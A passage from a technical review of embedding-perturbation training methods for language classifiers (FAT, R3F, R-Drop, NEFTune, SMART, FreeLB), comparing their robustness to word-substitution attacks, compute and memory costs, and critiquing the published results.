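The preprint has a more practical test of whether perturbations last. Its FAT-I variant computes new perturbations only every I epochs and otherwise adds the stored ones unchanged. An epoch with stored perturbations takes one pass per batch, the same as ordinary training, so I epochs take I + 1 passes instead of 2I. With I = 2, FAT-I saves a quarter of the computation, and accuracy under TextFooler fell from 70.8% to 68.8% on IMDB and from 62.3% to 60.4% on AGNEWS. With I = 3, it saves a third, and accuracy on IMDB fell to 64.0%. Perturbations one epoch old are evidently still useful, and those two epochs old somewhat less so.

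### FAT's accuracy and training time

The table shows BERT's accuracy under TextFooler. DBPEDIA is a dataset of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories. Flooding-X stops the training loss from falling below a set level. The PGD version uses five steps and no projection.

| Training | IMDB | AGNEWS | QNLI | DBPEDIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.5 | 20.5 | 5.3 | 19.0 |
| PGD, 10 epochs | 26.3 | 37.2 | 28.1 | 66.5 |
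| TAVAT | 27.6 | 39.7 | 32.3 | |
| Flooding-X | 40.5 | 42.4 | 27.9 | 28.6 |
| FAT, 10 epochs | 37.8 | 37.1 | 29.1 | |
| FAT without memory, 30 epochs | 67.3 | 60.8 | 44.8 | 90.8 |
| FAT, 30 epochs | 70.8 | 62.3 | 48.3 | 92.0 |

FAT matched or exceeded the clean accuracy of ordinary training on all four datasets. Thirty epochs of FAT and ten epochs of five-step PGD both take 60 passes per training text, so the comparison with PGD is computationally fair.

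Most of FAT's advantage comes from the extra epochs. After ten epochs, FAT was about level with PGD on two datasets and 11.5 points ahead on IMDB. When Yang and colleagues trained PGD for 30 epochs on IMDB as well, it slightly outperformed FAT without memory and slightly underperformed full FAT. FAT's single step thus gives nearly the same result as PGD, and without memory it takes a third of the time.

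The memory itself adds less. Across both models and three attacks, it raised accuracy in 13 of 15 comparisons, and the average gain over all 15 was 2.7 points. Both exceptions were on AGNEWS. Each accuracy was measured on 800 texts and has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so single differences are weak evidence, but the overall pattern suggests that the memory helps.

FAT's large lead over TAVAT on BERT is less reliable, because Yang and colleagues took most of the IMDB and AGNEWS baselines from another paper. When they ran the competing methods themselves on RoBERTa, TAVAT reached 66.8% on IMDB and FAT 74.4%, a lead of about 8 points, compared with 43 on BERT. The results for Flooding-X are also disputed. In *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu and Rao (2023) found that flooding alone left BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 between 4% and 7.5%,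 compared with 7% for ordinary training.

Yang and colleagues did not test FreeLB++, and Li and colleagues tested it with different limits on the attacks. But ordinary BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on AGNEWS was similar in both papers, so the gains there are roughly comparable. FreeLB++ gained 32 points and FAT gained 42. FreeLB++ would take 300 passes per text over ten epochs (30 per epoch), compared with FAT's 60.

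### Why longer training might help

Yang and colleagues argue that clean accuracy settles within a few epochs while robustness takes longer. On IMDB, RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler attack rose from 30.9% after about 5 hours of FAT to 64.9% after 7 and 74.4% after 10. They give no result for ordinary fine-tuning over 30 epochs, so it is unclear how much long training would improve robustness without perturbations.

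Zhu and Rao found evidence to the contrary. They trained BERT on SST-2 for 100 epochs with FreeLB and TAVAT, using ten ascent steps. The loss on perturbed training texts fell almost to zero within a few epochs, but the loss on test texts under a ten-step PGD attack kept rising. They call this robust overfitting and attribute it to the model memorising the perturbed training data. The loss on training texts also rose sharply when they attacked those texts with more than about ten steps.

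The two findings may be compatible, since the loss can rise while accuracy holds steady if the model becomes more confident in its mistakes. High confidence also hinders attacks like TextFooler, which rely on small changes in the model's scores. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* calls this effect an illusion of robustness. Part of FAT's gain from long training could be such an illusion.

Results under an attack that uses the model's gradients give some idea of how large that part is. Under GBDA, which has access to the weights and searches over probabilities of words, ordinary BERT kept 0.4% accuracy on both IMDB and AGNEWS, while FAT kept 46.8% and 26.5%. This is a substantial gain, though well below FAT's results under TextFooler. FAT gave little protection against MAYA, an attack that can rephrase whole sentences, with 8.8% accuracy on IMDB compared with 4.3% for ordinary training.

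### Catastrophic overfitting

In image classification, networks trained with a single-step attack can overfit to that weak attack. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a network trained on CIFAR-10 with the fast gradient sign method. Around epoch 13, its accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack dropped suddenly, while its accuracy under the single-step attack jumped. According to *SORA*, accuracy under multi-step attacks can fall to 0% within a few epochs.

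*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-Step Adversarial Training* (Kim et al.) traces the collapse to training only on perturbations of the maximum size. The network learns to classify the end point of the step correctly, but its decision boundary becomes distorted, so smaller perturbations in the same direction can fool the network.

FAT seems to be at risk because its perturbations all have a length between about 0.2 and 0.23, but it resembles some of the remedies used for images. *SORA* lists methods that, like FAT, start the search from earlier perturbations. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) prevented the collapse by adding strong noise before the step and not clipping perturbations to the radius. FAT doesn't clip them either, but its noise is weak compared with its step. Even strong noise fails at larger radii, according to *On Using Certified Training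 towards Empirical Robustness* (2024).

There appear to be no published reports of catastrophic overfitting in text models trained with embedding perturbations. In the preprint, Yang and colleagues trained FAT for up to 40 epochs. Accuracy under TextFooler attack levelled off after 30 epochs on AGNEWS and QNLI and fell slightly on IMDB, with no sudden collapse.

Fine-tuning may be less prone to this collapse than training from scratch. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) fine-tuned a pre-trained image transformer with single-step perturbations. Training was stable at the two usual radii, 4/255 and 8/255, where accuracy under PGD was on average only 0.39 and 1.39 points lower, respectively, than after seven-step PGD training, which took four times as long. The collapse appeared only at larger radii when they updated all the weights,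 and never appeared, even at 32/255, when they trained only the final layer. They suggest that limiting how far the model's features can change stops it from reaching the solutions that cause the collapse.

However, their model had already gone through adversarial training before fine-tuning, and BERT has not. The evidence for FAT also comes mostly from word-substitution attacks, while the collapse in images appears under multi-step attacks in the same space that training perturbed. A direct test would be to run a long PGD search on the embeddings of a FAT-trained model, or to compare its single-step and multi-step perturbations. Yang and colleagues made that comparison only for models trained with ordinary fine-tuning and PGD.

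## R3F: random noise instead of a search

FAT reduces the search for a perturbation to one ascent step, and R3F removes it. *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) keeps SMART's smoothness penalty but applies it to a copy of the text with random noise added to its embeddings. The method needs an extra forward pass for the noisy copy, but no gradient with respect to the embeddings.

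### R3F and R4F

R3F is short for "robust representations through regularized fine-tuning". For a text with embeddings X and label y, it minimises

$$L\big(f_\theta(X),y\big)+\lambda\,\ell_s\big(f_\theta(X),f_\theta(X+z)\big),\qquad z_{ij}\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)\ \text{ or }\ z_{ij}\sim U(-\sigma,\sigma)$$

where ℓ_s is the symmetrised KL divergence that SMART uses. Aghajanyan and colleagues set σ to 10⁻⁵ in all their experiments and tried values of λ from 0.1 to 5 on GLUE. A 128-token text in BERT-base has 128 × 768, or 98,304, embedding entries, so normal noise of this size has a total length of about 0.003. FreeLB's radii on the eight main GLUE tasks are at least 50 times as large.

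R4F adds a limit on the classification head, the small part of the network that turns the encoder's representation of a text into label probabilities. It divides each weight matrix in the head by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. This makes the head 1-Lipschitz, meaning its output never changes by more than its input does. In the summarisation models, the head has no weights of its own, so only R3F applies.

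### The trust-region argument

Aghajanyan and colleagues derive R3F from trust-region methods in four steps:

1. Each update should reduce the loss while changing the distribution of the encoder's representations by only a fixed amount, measured by KL divergence.
2. Nobody can compute that distribution directly, so the constraint applies to the model's output probabilities instead, with a 1-Lipschitz head.
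3. Solving this problem exactly would require inverting a huge matrix, so SMART's smoothness penalty takes its place.
4. The penalty contains a maximum that is too hard to compute, so a random sample replaces it.

Step 2 relies on a proof that the representations change no more than the outputs do. The proof uses the change-of-variables formula for probability densities, which requires an invertible head. But RoBERTa-large's head turns 1,024 numbers into two or three probabilities, so it can't be invertible. For such a head, the data-processing inequality gives the opposite bound, that the outputs change no more than the representations do. For example, a two-label head might respond to only one direction in the representation, and fine-tuning could then change the representation along all the others without affecting the output. The Lipschitz limit doesn't help, because it also restricts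 only how much the outputs can change.

A trust region compares the model before and after an update on the same text. Step 3 replaces this with the smoothness penalty, which compares the same model's outputs on two versions of a text. SMART's proximal term makes the before-and-after comparison, but R3F leaves it out. A model that gave the same answer to every text would have a smoothness penalty of zero, however far it had moved from its pre-trained state.

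The argument is therefore better understood as motivation than as a derivation. Step 4 is a separate problem, and a calculation can test it.

### How much of the maximum a random sample finds

If the loss is roughly linear, a random shift of N entries typically changes it about 1/√N as much as a shift of the same length along the gradient. For 98,304 entries, this is about 1/314. The random shift is equally likely to raise or lower the loss, so this first-order effect averages to zero.

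The average effect of noise comes from curvature. For noise of length r, where the λ_i are the curvatures of the loss along its N main directions,

$$\mathbb E_z\big[L(X+z)\big]-L(X)\approx\frac{r^2}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i$$

Training on noisy text therefore penalises the average curvature, while ascent looks for the most harmful direction.

Only the divergence's curvature matters for R3F's penalty, as in virtual adversarial training. With two labels, only one of the 98,304 curvatures is non-zero, so the average penalty from noise is 1/98,304 of the penalty from the worst perturbation of the same length.

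The gap is similar under SMART's own limit. If SMART's search works as published, it moves nearly every entry by 10⁻⁵ in the harmful direction. If the entries of the gradient are roughly normally distributed, this changes a two-label margin about 250 times as much as normal noise with σ = 10⁻⁵ does, and the penalty is about 63,000 times as large.

If RoBERTa's margin falls by about 5 per unit of radius, as estimated earlier, R3F's noise changes the margin by about 0.00005. Even with λ = 5, the penalty on a confidently classified text is roughly one eighty-millionth of the ordinary loss. The estimate is crude, but it would have to be wrong by several orders of magnitude for the noise to matter.

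If the noise were large enough, the calculation implies that its effect would depend on the task. With two labels, noise and search penalise the same quantity, so with a suitable λ noise should help clean accuracy and robustness as much as search does. When there are many possible outputs, noise spreads the penalty over many directions and can leave the model's output changing sharply along one of them. That should matter most under attack, but Aghajanyan and colleagues report no attacks on their models.

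### GLUE results over ten seeds

Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with ten random seeds per task, after choosing the best settings for each method. Their baseline is ordinary fine-tuning with longer training and a correction to the optimiser. The table shows median development scores. The FreeLB scores are Zhu and colleagues' medians over five seeds.

| Task | Improved ordinary fine-tuning | R3F | FreeLB |
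|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 90.8 | 91.1 | 90.6 |
| RTE | 87.4 | 88.4 | 88.1 |
| QNLI | 92.5 | 95.1 | 95.0 |
| MRPC | 89.1 | 91.2 | 91.4 |
| CoLA | 68.4 | 70.6 | 71.1 |
| SST-2 | 96.9 | 96.2 | 96.8 |

R3F and FreeLB each lead on three tasks, and the gaps are small. R3F beats its baseline on five tasks but not on SST-2, although the paper describes the improvement as unanimous. The largest gain, on QNLI, is doubtful because RoBERTa's developers had reached 94.7 with ordinary fine-tuning, well above the paper's baseline.

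R3F's gains are smaller in the best of the ten runs than in the median. On MRPC, its lead over the baseline falls from 2.1 points in the median to 0.5 in the best run (91.6 against 91.1). R3F's best scores were 71.2 on CoLA and 97.0 on SST-2, compared with 69.4 and 96.9 for the baseline. Part of R3F's benefit on MRPC seems to be that it makes poor runs less common.

The paper's main comparison with FreeLB uses R3F's maximum scores but FreeLB's medians. This favours R3F, because the best of ten normally distributed scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. On CoLA, for example, R3F's 71.2 appears slightly better than FreeLB's 71.1, but R3F's median is half a point lower. On RTE, even R3F's best run scored 88.5, below the 92.0 that Jiang and colleagues published for SMART.

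R4F did not improve on R3F overall. Its median accuracy on MNLI was 90.0, below both R3F and the baseline. MNLI's development set is large, so the limit on the classification head probably lowered accuracy there.

### Other languages and summarisation

XNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, in 15 languages. Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, and tested it on languages that were not in the fine-tuning data. They expected R3F to help because a model that drifts from its pre-trained state may lose what it learned about other languages.

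Average accuracy over five runs rose from 80.9% to 81.2% with R3F and 81.4% with R4F. The R4F result matched InfoXLM, which had needed new pre-training. R4F improved accuracy in 14 languages and R3F in 11. Accuracy in Swahili fell by more than a point with both methods, the kind of loss they should have prevented.

The R3F paper tests summarisation by adding R3F's penalty to the training of BART, a model that generates text. ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one, rose from 44.16 to 44.38 on CNN and Daily Mail news articles, from 39.29 to 40.45 on the Gigaword headline dataset, and from 24.19 to 30.31 on Reddit posts. The paper gives no results for FreeLB or SMART on these datasets, so the gains don't show whether noise can replace a search in text generation.

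### Representational collapse

Aghajanyan and colleagues attribute R3F's gains to less "representational collapse", in which fine-tuning reduces a pre-trained model's broadly useful representations to what one task requires. The distance between old and new representations is a poor measure of collapse, since adding a constant to every vector increases the distance without losing any information. They instead used probing, where they froze a fine-tuned encoder and trained only a linear layer on top of it for a different task.

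The R3F paper fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2 with several methods and probed each resulting model on six other GLUE tasks. R3F or R4F scored highest on every task, SMART scored lower, and ordinary fine-tuning did worst. The paper also fine-tuned a model with each of R3F, R4F and ordinary fine-tuning on SST-2, QNLI, QQP and RTE in turn, probing it on SST-2 along the way. The R3F and R4F models kept more of their SST-2 accuracy than the ordinary one. Over three cycles of this sequence, R4F again preserved more than ordinary fine-tuning.

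In these experiments, R3F's representations were more useful for other tasks, but that may not be why its GLUE scores were higher. The training method could have produced both effects separately.

Later work also contradicts the probing results. In *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT-large on eight tasks and probed each model on twelve others. The average probing score was 38.5 with R3F and 39.4 with improved ordinary fine-tuning. The two methods also scored almost the same, 397 and 396, on a measure of how widely the representations spread out.

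Their own method, REPINA, directly penalises changes in the representations:

$$L+\lambda\min_{\phi\in\Phi}\sum_x\big\|h_{\text{pre}}(x)-\phi(h_{\text{fine}}(x))\big\|_2^2$$

Here h_pre and h_fine are the encoder's representations before and after fine-tuning. The set Φ contains the changes the method doesn't penalize. One version penalizes every change, while another lets a small network φ reconstruct the old representation from the new one. Their average probing scores were 48.1 and 47.1, respectively. The contrast with R3F is expected given the gap in the trust-region argument, since stable outputs don't guarantee stable representations.

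Razdaibiedina and colleagues also measured ordinary accuracy on 13 tasks. R3F was better than the improved baseline on six, worse on five and equal on two. Its average was 1.4 points higher, but only 0.2 points higher without SciTail, a dataset of science questions on which R3F scored 86.5 and the baseline 71.6. When they made 10% of the training labels wrong, R3F averaged 52.4 over the 13 tasks and the baseline averaged 58.0.

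The comparison may understate R3F's benefits. It used one learning rate for every method and excluded failed runs from the main results, although more stable training may be one of R3F's strengths. It also limited the largest training sets to 10,000 examples.

Another baseline trained on the correct labels with noise of about 10⁻⁵ added to the embeddings, without penalising changes in the output. It did at least as well as R3F on 12 of the 13 tasks. With so little noise, something other than the perturbation probably made the difference.

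### Two dropout masks

One candidate is dropout. If the clean and noisy passes use different dropout masks, their outputs differ even without the added noise, so R3F's penalty also trains the model to give consistent outputs under different masks.

*Source code for pytext.models.r3f_models*, an R3F implementation in Facebook's own software library, runs the network once on the clean embeddings and once on the noisy ones. Nothing in this code makes the two runs share a dropout mask, so ordinary dropout would draw a new one each time. The published results may come from different code, but sharing a mask would take an extra step there too, as it does in FreeLB. The example command released with *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* sets dropout to 0.1.

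Dropout at that rate sets a tenth of the affected values to zero and enlarges the others to compensate. The typical change is a third of a value's size. Even for a value of 0.01, this is about 0.003, more than 300 times R3F's noise. If the masks differ, nearly all of the penalty therefore comes from dropout.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *R-Drop*, penalise exactly this difference, without any noise on the embeddings. R-Drop runs each text through the network twice with different masks and minimises

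$$-\log p_1(y)-\log p_2(y)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\ell_s(p_1,p_2)$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two sets of output probabilities. According to the *Appendix for “R-Drop”*, the GLUE experiments used a dropout rate of 0.1 and the same number of updates per task as R3F. The table compares development scores for RoBERTa-large, using R3F's best run out of ten.

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | R3F, best run | R-Drop |
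|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 90.2 | 91.1 | 90.9 |
| QQP | 92.2 | 92.4 | 92.5 |
| RTE | 86.6 | 88.5 | 88.4 |
| MRPC | 90.9 | 91.6 | 91.4 |
| CoLA | 68.0 | 71.2 | 70.0 |
| SST-2 | 96.4 | 97.0 | 96.9 |

R-Drop's average gain on these tasks is about three-quarters of R3F's, and most of the difference comes from CoLA. Dropout alone could therefore account for most of R3F's gain.

In German-to-English translation, R-Drop raised the BLEU score, a measure of similarity to human translations, from 34.64 to 37.25. Running each text twice without the divergence penalty raised it only to 34.93, so most of the gain came from the penalty.

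Aghajanyan and colleagues don't report running R3F with σ = 0 or with the same dropout mask for both passes. Either experiment would show whether the noise contributes anything.

### Whether the noise survives 16-bit arithmetic

The released example command also trains in 16-bit arithmetic, which saves memory by storing numbers less precisely. The usual 16-bit format keeps 11 significant binary digits, so neighbouring numbers between 1/32 and 1/16 are about 0.00003 apart. Addition rounds to the nearest one, so adding less than about 0.000015 to a number in this range leaves it unchanged.

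Uniform noise with σ = 10⁻⁵ never exceeds 0.00001, so rounding removes it from embedding entries larger than 1/32 in absolute value. The noise changes entries between 1/64 and 1/32 about a quarter of the time, and entries between 1/128 and 1/64 about 60% of the time. When it does, rounding moves the entry to a neighbouring number.

Facebook's implementation converts the noise to the number format of the embeddings before adding it, so drawing the noise at higher precision would not help. The amount of noise that reaches the network depends on how many embedding entries are small, because rounding can remove the noise added to larger ones. The differences caused by dropout are much too large to be rounded away.

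### Noise and search with the same penalty

In *Posterior Differential Regularization with f-divergence for Improving Model Robustness* (2020), Cheng, Liu and colleagues compared random noise with searched perturbations. They fine-tuned BERT-base with a penalty on how much the perturbation changed its output, measuring the change in three ways. One version moved each token's embedding by 0.001 in a random direction, and the other searched for the most harmful direction.

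The table shows the results for KL divergence. The SQuAD columns give F1 scores, and the others give accuracy. HANS uses sentence pairs in which the conclusion contains only words from the premise, to test whether models rely on shared words. AddSent adds a distracting sentence to passages from SQuAD 1.1.

| Training | SST-2 | MNLI | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | HANS | AddSent (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
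| Ordinary | 92.3 | 84.5 | 88.5 | 76.5 | 58.4 | 54.0 |
| Random noise | 93.0 | 84.8 | 89.3 | 77.6 | 59.9 | 55.2 |
| Search | 93.1 | 85.3 | 89.9 | 78.9 | 67.7 | 60.6 |

On the four ordinary tests, noise gave roughly half the benefit of a search. Averaged over the three measures of change, the search beat noise by 0.1 points on SST-2, 0.4 on MNLI, 0.5 on SQuAD 1.1 and 1.6 on SQuAD 2.0. This fits the curvature calculation, which predicts little difference in kind between noise and a search when there are two labels, and more when there are many outputs. SST-2 has two labels and MNLI three, while a SQuAD model assigns a probability to every possible position of the answer. But four datasets are too few to rule out other explanations.

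The search helped more than noise on HANS and AddSent. Across these and a milder version of AddSent, noise raised the average score by 1.4 to 3.1 points, depending on the measure of change, and the search by 4.4 to 6.8. Both tests use fixed texts, so they don't measure accuracy under attack, but they are the best evidence here that noise is a poor substitute for the search when the test text is deliberately misleading.

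Noise did better than a search when a model trained on SST-2 sentences classified the longer reviews in IMDB. All three versions with noise scored between 88.3% and 88.7%, above the 87.7% from ordinary training. The versions with a search scored between 86.7% and 88.3%. But the search generally did better on biomedical questions.

Dropout may also have contributed to these results. By the earlier estimate, random shifts of 0.001 per token are too small to have much direct effect, yet the noise improved every score in the table. If the clean and perturbed passes used different dropout masks, the random-noise and search versions would have benefited equally from dropout, and the difference between their scores would still measure what the search adds.

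### Searching on only half the batches

*RanAT4BIE* (Chen, Lv and Su, 2025) uses "random" in a different sense. Before each batch, the method randomly chooses, with equal odds, between ordinary training and adversarial training. The adversarial perturbations come from a gradient search, not random noise.

They fine-tuned PubMedBERT, a biomedical BERT, to find names of chemicals and diseases and identify relations between substances. Searching on only about half of the batches didn't reduce the small benefit for clean text. Averaged over four search methods (a single gradient step, PGD, FreeLB and SMART) and six datasets, the F1 score was 85.9, compared with 85.8 when searching on every batch. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 85.1.

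By the paper's formula, the saving in computation is 25% with one step and 37.5% with three, and it approaches the advertised 50% only as the number of steps grows. Chen and colleagues didn't test their models against adversarial attacks or include a version with random noise, so their results don't show whether the remaining searches were necessary.

### Noisy embeddings in instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a language model to follow written requests, usually from examples of requests with good answers. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, added random noise to the embeddings during this training and kept the usual loss. Their method has no search, no smoothness penalty and no additional pass. For a text of n tokens with d entries per embedding, the noisy input is

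$$X+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{nd}}\,u,\qquad u_{ij}\sim U(-1,1)$$

NEFTune takes its scaling from FreeLB, and its noise is the same as FreeLB's random start with a radius of α, where α is the noise level rather than a step size. With α = 5, the noise has a typical length of 5/√3, or about 2.9. R3F's uniform noise has a length of about 0.002 for a 128-token text. The lengths aren't directly comparable because the models differ, but R3F's noise seems negligible and NEFTune's clearly is not.

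AlpacaEval used GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 requests with those of an older OpenAI model. In results from 2023, GPT-4 preferred LLaMA-2-7B's answers 29.8% of the time when the model was trained on the Alpaca dataset without noise, and 64.7% of the time when it was trained with noise. Noise raised the average over four training datasets from 57.7% to 72.8%. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same.

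Much of the change was in answer length. The Alpaca-trained model's average answer grew from 375 to 1,062 characters, and AlpacaEval tends to favour longer answers. To test whether length explained the higher score, Jain and colleagues made an ordinary LLaMA-1 model write more. When they asked it for long and comprehensive answers, its score rose from 32.4% to 48.0% and its answers averaged 621 characters. When they prevented it from stopping early, its answers were as long as NEFTune's, but it scored only 38.6%, compared with 62.0% for NEFTune. Length therefore explains part of the gain but probably not all of it, although text that a model adds because it can't stop may be worse than a naturally long answer.

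The automated judge, GPT-4, also favoured NEFTune more strongly than people did. When the researchers compared 140 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote each one, they preferred NEFTune's in 88 cases and the ordinary model's in 30, with 22 draws. Excluding draws, NEFTune won 74.6% of these comparisons, while GPT-4 gave it a score of 92.8% on the same pairs.

The NEFTune paper suggests that noise stops the model from memorising the exact wording and length of its training answers. The model trained with noise had a higher loss on its training data and a slightly lower loss on a different instruction dataset, which fits this idea. The paper acknowledges that it has no conclusive explanation and did not rigorously test the effect on safety, such as whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

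The NEFTune paper also compares its method with FreeLB on LLaMA-1-7B. With ChatGPT as the judge, ordinary training scored 62.3%, FreeLB with tuned settings 63.5%, and NEFTune 67.5%. Random noise therefore worked better than a gradient search in this test. But the scores measure which answers the judge preferred, so they are only weak evidence of accuracy or resistance to attack.

Researchers have kept developing and using the idea. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) adapts the amount of noise during fine-tuning and reports fewer invented facts, with no loss on standard language tests. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) adds uniform noise of magnitude 0.1 while training a model to find names, dates and amounts in 1,693 financial sentences. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) leaves the original embeddings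 unchanged and appends random ones to the input, without fine-tuning.

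## What each method costs and what robustness it buys

The main argument for R3F is that it needs less compute than FreeLB or SMART. Aghajanyan and colleagues support this with a table of forward and backward passes, counting each backward pass as two forward passes. Ordinary fine-tuning takes the equivalent of 3 forward passes per batch, R3F takes 4, and FreeLB and SMART each take 3 + 3S, where S is the number of ascent steps. By this count, R3F would need only a third more compute than ordinary fine-tuning, while SMART with one ascent step would need twice as much as ordinary fine-tuning.

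### A recount from the algorithms

R3F takes two forward passes and the work of two backward passes, which comes to 2 + 4 = 6 units of compute, or two ordinary steps. Its penalty compares the output on the clean text with the output on the noisy copy, and the published loss treats neither as a constant, so the gradient has to flow back through both copies. The figure for R3F includes only one backward pass. A program can handle both copies in a single backward call, but that call does twice the work of a backward pass through one copy.

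FreeLB-K makes K full passes, which take 3K units of compute. This agrees with the table if S counts only the K − 1 ascent steps that affect the weights. FreeLB-2, which Zhu and colleagues used on four GLUE tasks, therefore takes as much compute as R3F.

SMART with one ascent step needs four forward passes: the clean text, the noisy starting point, the final perturbation, and the clean text again through the averaged model. It also needs three backward passes, one for the search and two for the weight update, which goes back through both the clean and the perturbed copy of the text. Counting a forward pass as one unit and a backward pass as two, the total is 10 units instead of 6. Of the four extra units, one comes from the averaged model and three come from the forward and backward pass through the second copy.

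| Method | Units per batch | Multiple of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, NEFTune | 3 | 1 |
| R3F, R-Drop, FreeLB-2, FAT | 6 | 2 |
| FreeLB-3, TAVAT with three steps | 9 | 3 |
| SMART with one step | 10 | 3.3 |
| PGD with three steps | 12 | 4 |
| FreeLB++ with 10 steps | 30 | 10 |
| FreeLB++ with 30 steps | 90 | 30 |

The figures in the table are for backward passes that compute all the gradients. PGD, FAT and SMART could skip the weight gradients during the search and save one unit per ascent step, but FreeLB can't because it uses them. Total compute also grows with the number of epochs, so FAT's 30 epochs take six times as much as ten epochs of ordinary training.

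Two methods that need the same number of passes through the network can still differ in speed. R3F can process the clean and noisy copies of an input in one larger batch, whereas ascent steps must run one after another.

### Memory

Training stores the network's activations from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. FreeLB finishes each backward pass before starting the next forward pass, so it stores activations for one copy of the batch at a time. R3F and SMART compare the outputs from two copies of the batch and normally store activations for both, which doubles activation memory unless the batch is smaller.

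Aghajanyan and colleagues write that R3F needs a fraction of the memory overhead of SMART and FreeLB, but their paper gives no memory figures. Judging from the algorithms, R3F seems to have more memory overhead than FreeLB.

SMART also stores the averaged weights. Jiang and colleagues' model has 356 million parameters, so a second set of weights takes about 1.4 gigabytes at four bytes each. Fine-tuning with Adam, a common optimiser, already stores four numbers per parameter, so the averaged weights increase that storage by a quarter. FreeLB's perturbations take only about 13 megabytes for 32 texts of 128 tokens in BERT-base, and TAVAT's table takes about 94 megabytes.

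### Measured training times

In *Flooding-X*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) timed one epoch of BERT-base training on a single graphics card, with five steps for every adversarial method. The table gives the time for ordinary training in seconds and the other times as multiples of it. InfoBERT is adversarial training with two added penalties that control which information the model takes from individual words.

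| Training | SST-2 | QNLI | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, seconds | 260 | 1,193 | 1,059 |
| Flooding | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| TAVAT | 3.7 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| FreeLB | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| PGD | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| InfoBERT | 8.4 | 10.1 | 18.2 |

On each dataset, PGD takes about one ordinary epoch longer than FreeLB, as expected from the recount. Both take roughly one ordinary epoch less than expected from their number of passes, which is five for FreeLB and six for PGD. This may be partly because some work, such as loading the data and updating the weights, happens only once per batch.

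The R3F paper plots training times for SST-2, but these are the times until a run reaches its best checkpoint, so they depend on both how long each step takes and how many steps the run happens to need.

### Radii in one unit

The methods also differ in how far they move the embeddings, which the number of passes doesn't measure. In a 128-token text, SMART's limit of 10⁻⁵ per embedding entry allows a perturbation with a total Euclidean length of about 0.003. R3F's normally distributed noise typically has about the same length. FreeLB's usual radii, 0.15 to 0.6, are about 50 to 190 times as large.

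The gap is wider for a single token. SMART can move one embedding by at most 10⁻⁵ × √768, or about 0.0003. FreeLB can use its whole radius on one token, moving that embedding at least 540 times as far. This difference matters against attacks that change only a few words.

Random noise also has less effect than its length suggests, because hardly any of it points along the gradient. The right-hand column below shows estimates of how far each method moves in the direction that raises its loss or penalty. These estimates assume that this direction stays the same during the search and that SMART's search works as published.

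| Method | Limit or typical length | Movement along the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| R3F, normal noise | 0.003 | 0.00001 |
| SMART | 0.003 | 0.0025 |
| FreeLB | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| FAT | 0.2 to 0.25 | 0.2 |
| FreeLB++, 30 steps of 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.6 |

R3F and FAT both take two passes per batch, but FAT moves the embeddings 20,000 times as far along the gradient as R3F does. SMART takes more passes than either and moves the embeddings about 1/80 as far as FAT does.

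A stated radius can also overstate how far the search goes. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* used a radius of 1 for PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT, but with five steps of 0.03 and a starting magnitude of 0.05. If 0.05 is the length of the starting noise, an ordinary search can't get further than 0.2 from the original embedding. With these settings, PGD raised BERT's accuracy on SST-2 from 6.6% to 8.7% under TextFooler and from 28.1% to 34.3% under TextBugger.

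### Adversarial GLUE

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested SMART, FreeLB and InfoBERT on the same altered texts in *Adversarial GLUE*. They applied word swaps, typos, rewording and distracting additions to five GLUE tasks, and included tests that people had written or designed.

Most of the automatic attacks generated texts against ordinary BERT and RoBERTa models, and these texts were kept only if they fooled all three target models. Texts were discarded if a word-level attack had changed more than 15% of the words. Five people then labelled each remaining text, and at least four had to agree on the original label. The filters removed around 90% of the texts that had fooled a model, leaving a final test set of 4,978 texts.

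The last three columns of the table are averages of the published scores over four tasks, five kinds of word-level change and four human-crafted collections.

| Model | Ordinary GLUE | Adversarial GLUE | Without RTE | Word-level changes | Human-crafted tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 91.4 | 50.2 | 51.4 | 56.0 | 29.5 |
| with SMART | 92.6 | 53.7 | 49.5 | 62.0 | 28.7 |
| with FreeLB | 92.3 | 50.5 | 47.6 | 52.3 | 46.1 |
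| with InfoBERT | 89.1 | 46.0 | 47.7 | 55.4 | 33.7 |

SMART's lead of 3.5 points depends entirely on RTE, where it scores 70.4 and ordinary RoBERTa scores 45.4. RTE contributes only 304 texts, and fine-tuning on it is often unstable. Without RTE, SMART and FreeLB both score below ordinary RoBERTa. SMART also lowered BERT-large's overall score from 33.7 to 30.3.

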